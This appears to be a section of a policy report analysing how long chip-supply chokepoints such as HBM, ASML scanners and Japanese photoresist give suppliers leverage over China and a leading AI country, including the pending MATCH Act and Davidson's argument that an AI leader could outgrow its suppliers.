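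## How long suppliers keep their bargaining power

Saving two years in a ten-year replication programme sounds modest, but it could halve the harm a supplier can threaten. A customer that loses its supplier doesn't suffer straight away, because it has stocks to use up and machines that still run. The shortage begins when these give out and ends when the replacement reaches volume production:

years of shortage = replication time − head start − years covered by stocks

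A customer's head start is the time it has already spent developing a replacement when deliveries stop. Suppose replication takes ten years, the customer began four years before deliveries stopped, and its stocks last two years. It then faces four years of shortage. If AI shortens the remaining six years of work by a third, the shortage falls to two years, and if AI halves them, it falls to one.

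A customer that expects a shortage to be brief has little reason to make concessions. The supplier therefore loses bargaining power every year that the customer works on a replacement or adds to its stocks, even if deliveries never stop.

### How long stocks and machines last

China has stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks, enough for at least 1.25 million AI processors if each takes eight. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use foreign HBM in about 510,000 chips in 2026, and at that rate the stockpile would last about two and a half years. If China has drawn on it steadily since the American controls of December 2024, it will run out around the middle of 2027. Smuggled memory would make it last longer. The amount remaining isn't public.

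A stock of scanners wears out rather than getting used up. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article, explains that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in customers' fabs to calibrate tools and replace parts. The Netherlands and Japan, unlike the United States, still allow this in China's advanced fabs, even for tools the companies could no longer sell there.

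Nobody knows how long the scanners would run without ASML. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants to end ASML's servicing, says Huawei's machines could become obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk cites experts who think China's most advanced tools would all be inoperable within a year, but it doubts that the fabs would stop so abruptly. ASML hires most of its field engineers for China locally, and they could keep repairing the same machines for a new employer.

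Parts would be harder to replace than people. The laser in a DUV scanner wears out, and the replacement usually comes from Cymer or Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing RSLaser might supply replacements instead, but that company's known prototype suits much older chips. A fab could strip broken scanners for parts to keep others running. If it lost a fifth of its scanners each year, it would still have about half after three years, so output would shrink gradually.

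A customer cut off from photoresist has the least time, because advanced resists keep for only three to six months. The table puts the three cases on one timeline, based on the assumption that scanners last one to five years without ASML and on earlier sections' estimates of when Chinese replacements will arrive.

| | Foreign HBM | ASML's immersion scanners | Japanese ArF resist |
|---|---|---|---|
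| Supply or servicing stops | December 2024 | Mid-2027 (hypothetical) | Early 2027 (hypothetical) |
| Stocks or machines give out | About mid-2027 | 2028 to 2032 | Mid-2027 |
| Chinese replacement in volume | About 2030 | 2031 to 2035, for 7-nanometre chips | 2031 or later |
| Length of shortage | About three years | None to seven years | Four years or more |

These shortages would be partial. CXMT will supply more HBM each year before 2030, and Huawei already sells a processor without it. A sudden loss of Japanese resist would push Chinese fabs to accept products like Nata's, which they have been slow to buy, so the four years could shrink. Even so, a resist worth a few hundred million dollars a year may give Japan faster-acting leverage over China's fabs than ASML's scanners give the Netherlands.

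### The MATCH Act

The US Congress is considering a bill that, as introduced, would bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold in China, Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. Lawmakers from both parties introduced the bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, in April 2026. That version would also ban exports of DUV scanners to all of China and restrict five named Chinese chip companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

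The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology. ChinaTalk says the United States could then, in theory, fine ASML, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. The office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the sponsors, presents the bill as a matter of fairness, because American toolmakers already face stricter limits than their foreign rivals.

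As of 8 December 2026, the bill isn't law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a version, and its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass by the end of the year. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's amendment package would include it. Senator Jim Banks said in early December that export-control legislation from Ricketts and others was "baked into" the defence bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

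Senator Ruben Gallego considers the MATCH Act too broad and wants changes first, which could delay it until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expects enough support in Congress for further limits on China. If the bill passed at the end of December 2026 and the 150 days began at once, the allies' deadline would fall at the end of May 2027.

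A law would also change how the United States can bargain. ChinaTalk argues that it would help American negotiators, who could tell China that only Congress can lift the controls. But they could no longer offer tools in exchange for concessions, and a threat to withhold a product gives bargaining power only if the other side believes it can get the product back by making concessions.

### When the copy is out of date

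While a follower works on its copy, the supplier keeps improving the original. CXMT's HBM3E, for example, arrived after the Korean firms had moved on to HBM4. A Chinese EUV scanner that enters volume production in 2036 might match the capabilities of ASML's machines in 2018.

The supplier still has something to offer in that case, but the customer can now refuse it and go on making chips. The cost of refusing depends on how fast the technology improves. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every three years, a country that stays six years behind pays four times as much for the same computation. If AI speeds up progress so that the amount doubles every year, the same lag makes computation 64 times as expensive. Faster replication may therefore help a follower little if AI speeds up the supplier just as much.

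An older product may still be enough for a country with other advantages. For example, if its AI software needs only a quarter as much computation as its rivals' software, it can pay four times as much per unit of computation and spend the same total.

Plentiful electricity helps in a more limited way, because a country that uses less efficient processors has to make more of them. A data centre with 50,000 modern processors that use 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, needs 100 megawatts. If older processors do half as much work with the same power, matching that data centre takes 100,000 of them and 200 megawatts. At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $53 million a year, while the extra 50,000 processors cost $1 billion at $20,000 each. Shortages of scanners or HBM also limit how many processors the country can make.

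### Do export controls speed up replication?

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Dassen has sales to protect, but Chinese fabs did turn to domestic tools after the 2023 restrictions, which partly supports his claim.

The opposing view is that China would have built up its domestic chip industry even without foreign export controls. SMEE and CXMT both began work years before the controls, and Beijing's rule on buying Chinese equipment would have raised the domestic share of equipment purchases anyway. The timing is inconclusive for EUV, because China's aggressive recruitment of foreign chip specialists and the Dutch limits on EUV exports both began in 2019.

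ChinaTalk finds the worry about indigenization weak overall, but accepts that the MATCH Act could speed up China's adoption of its own etching and deposition tools, which are already nearly good enough. For scanners, it thinks a servicing ban could instead stop China from making advanced chips for some years.

The two views fit different stages of replication. Beijing provided money and ambition before the controls. The controls then gave Chinese suppliers customers, who matter most in qualification and volume production. The controls have probably brought Chinese etching and deposition tools forward by a few years. They have probably done less for lenses and EUV mirrors, which Chinese firms still have to learn to make at all.

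Controls can be worthwhile even if they speed up replication. Suppose China would replace a tool in 2040 if it could buy it freely, and in 2036 if it couldn't. With controls, the supplier's government denies China the tool for the ten years before 2036 but gives up the four years of Chinese dependence after that. A government that expects the next few years of AI to be decisive would accept this exchange, but a company that hopes to sell to China for decades would not.

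Threatening a cut-off for years without carrying it out is a supplier's least useful choice, because the customer can build up stocks and work on a substitute while deliveries continue. Chinese fabs have known since April 2026 that ASML's servicing might end, and two of China's memory makers have reportedly stockpiled enough scanners for three years of expansion.

### Could the leader in AI do without everyone else?

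A country that leads in AI might depend on chokepoint suppliers for only a short time. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. Davidson's argument starts from an industrial explosion in which each doubling of output comes faster than the last. The essay models this with

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y is a country's output, Y₀ its output at the start, t the time that has passed, and k sets the pace. A bigger economy grows faster. If one country starts with 60 units of output and another with 40, the first country's output becomes infinite in the model when the second has only tripled its own, to 120. Real growth would hit limits long before that, but the gap could still become enormous.

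Countries that trade grow together like one large economy. A single country can outgrow the others only if it has more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, and Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise its share to about 70%.

Davidson then considers the objection that no country is self-sufficient. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, which would still leave the United States with more than half of the world's output. From that position, it could negotiate a deal that spared everyone the loss but still let it pull ahead. Or it could withdraw from trade gradually, without its output ever falling. If the economy were doubling every year, or even every week, the sacrifice would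 soon look small.

The reply depends on both sides losing about the same share of their output. If the United States has 60% of world output and loses two thirds of it, while the rest of the world has 40%, still includes ASML, Zeiss and TSMC, and loses only half, each side keeps 20% of the original world total and the American advantage is gone. The loss would also last as long as replication takes, and an economy can't double every week if its new chips depend on mirrors that take months to polish.

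The stronger part of Davidson's reply is that the leader can withdraw gradually. In the shortage formula, this means the leader keeps buying until its head start equals the full replication time, so no shortage occurs. Suppliers could anticipate this, but to prevent it they would have to give up a very large customer years in advance.

One reader of the essay thought Davidson was too cautious. The reader argued that a company with superintelligent AI could get around an uncooperative ASML by stealing its data, hiring its staff, buying the company or paying its suppliers to switch sides, and could then build its own machines in less than six months. Davidson agreed that ASML was one of the hardest cases. But he expected cooperation to be much more efficient than replacement, and pointed out that ASML could wait six months and work with the second-place AI company instead.

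Six months looks far too short judging by lithography so far, because ASML needs four to five months just to assemble an EUV machine from finished parts. Several of the reader's methods also amount to taking over the supply chain, which European governments could try to block. The reader argues more convincingly that if the leader's technology advances 100 times faster than today and its rivals have no comparable AI, whatever they copy will be obsolete before they can make it. Davidson answered that copying should speed up as much as inventing if both sides have good AI. So they mostly disagree about how far behind the second-best AI would be.

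Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that middle powers, countries with valuable industries but little prospect of leading in AI, should control what stays scarce. Leicht concedes that the United States could rebuild such industries at home and stop depending on these countries. That risk is greatest for products that AI could copy largely on a computer, such as design software, and smallest for EUV mirrors and proven resists.

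### What suppliers can do

A supplier can threaten a longer shortage if it delays the customer's work on a replacement before any cutoff, above all by continuing to sell good products at a tolerable price. It can also keep the customer's stocks low by delivering spare parts only when a machine needs them and having its own staff do difficult repairs. Guarding its databases and keeping experienced engineers would slow the replication itself.

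Suppliers gain most from acting together. If the Netherlands alone withheld its product, the United States could put all its money and AI into replacing that one product while Japan, Germany and South Korea went on selling theirs. If all four refused to sell, the United States would have to replace all their products, and the shortage would last until the slowest replacement was ready. But each of the four would be tempted to keep selling and let the others bear the losses.

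A supplier whose bargaining power will shrink has reason to use it early. It could ask now for guaranteed access to the leader's AI in return for continued deliveries. The leader might break that promise once it no longer needed the supplier, so it would be safer for the supplier to receive something in advance, such as computing capacity in its own country.

### Would allies really refuse?

Allies have defied the United States over export controls before. ChinaTalk recounts that in 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan lifted the sanctions a few months later.

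The Dutch have also responded firmly to the MATCH Act. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", as Quell reports. The Dutch parliament has written to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, and up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

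But ChinaTalk doubts that allies will break with Washington as they did in 1982. European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, whereas the MATCH Act mainly threatens the income of a few companies. Allies also didn't break with Washington over Greenland, NATO or access to Anthropic's Fable model, which ChinaTalk considers bigger grievances.

The Dutch are also defending only their right to sell to China. Refusing to sell to the United States would be a much larger step, and press accounts of the dispute mention no such threat. A refusal would hurt ASML quickly, because Cymer builds ASML's light sources in America. If the United States stopped exporting them in response, ASML could finish only the EUV machines for which it already had the parts. American fabs could keep using their installed scanners, and Cymer's engineers could maintain the light sources. The United States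 would probably hold out longer than the Dutch, at least for the first year or two.

A complete refusal is therefore hard to believe unless an ally thinks its security is at stake. Smaller steps are more credible, such as raising prices or serving European and Asian fabs first. ASML already expects more demand than it can meet, so it will have to decide which customers wait in any case.
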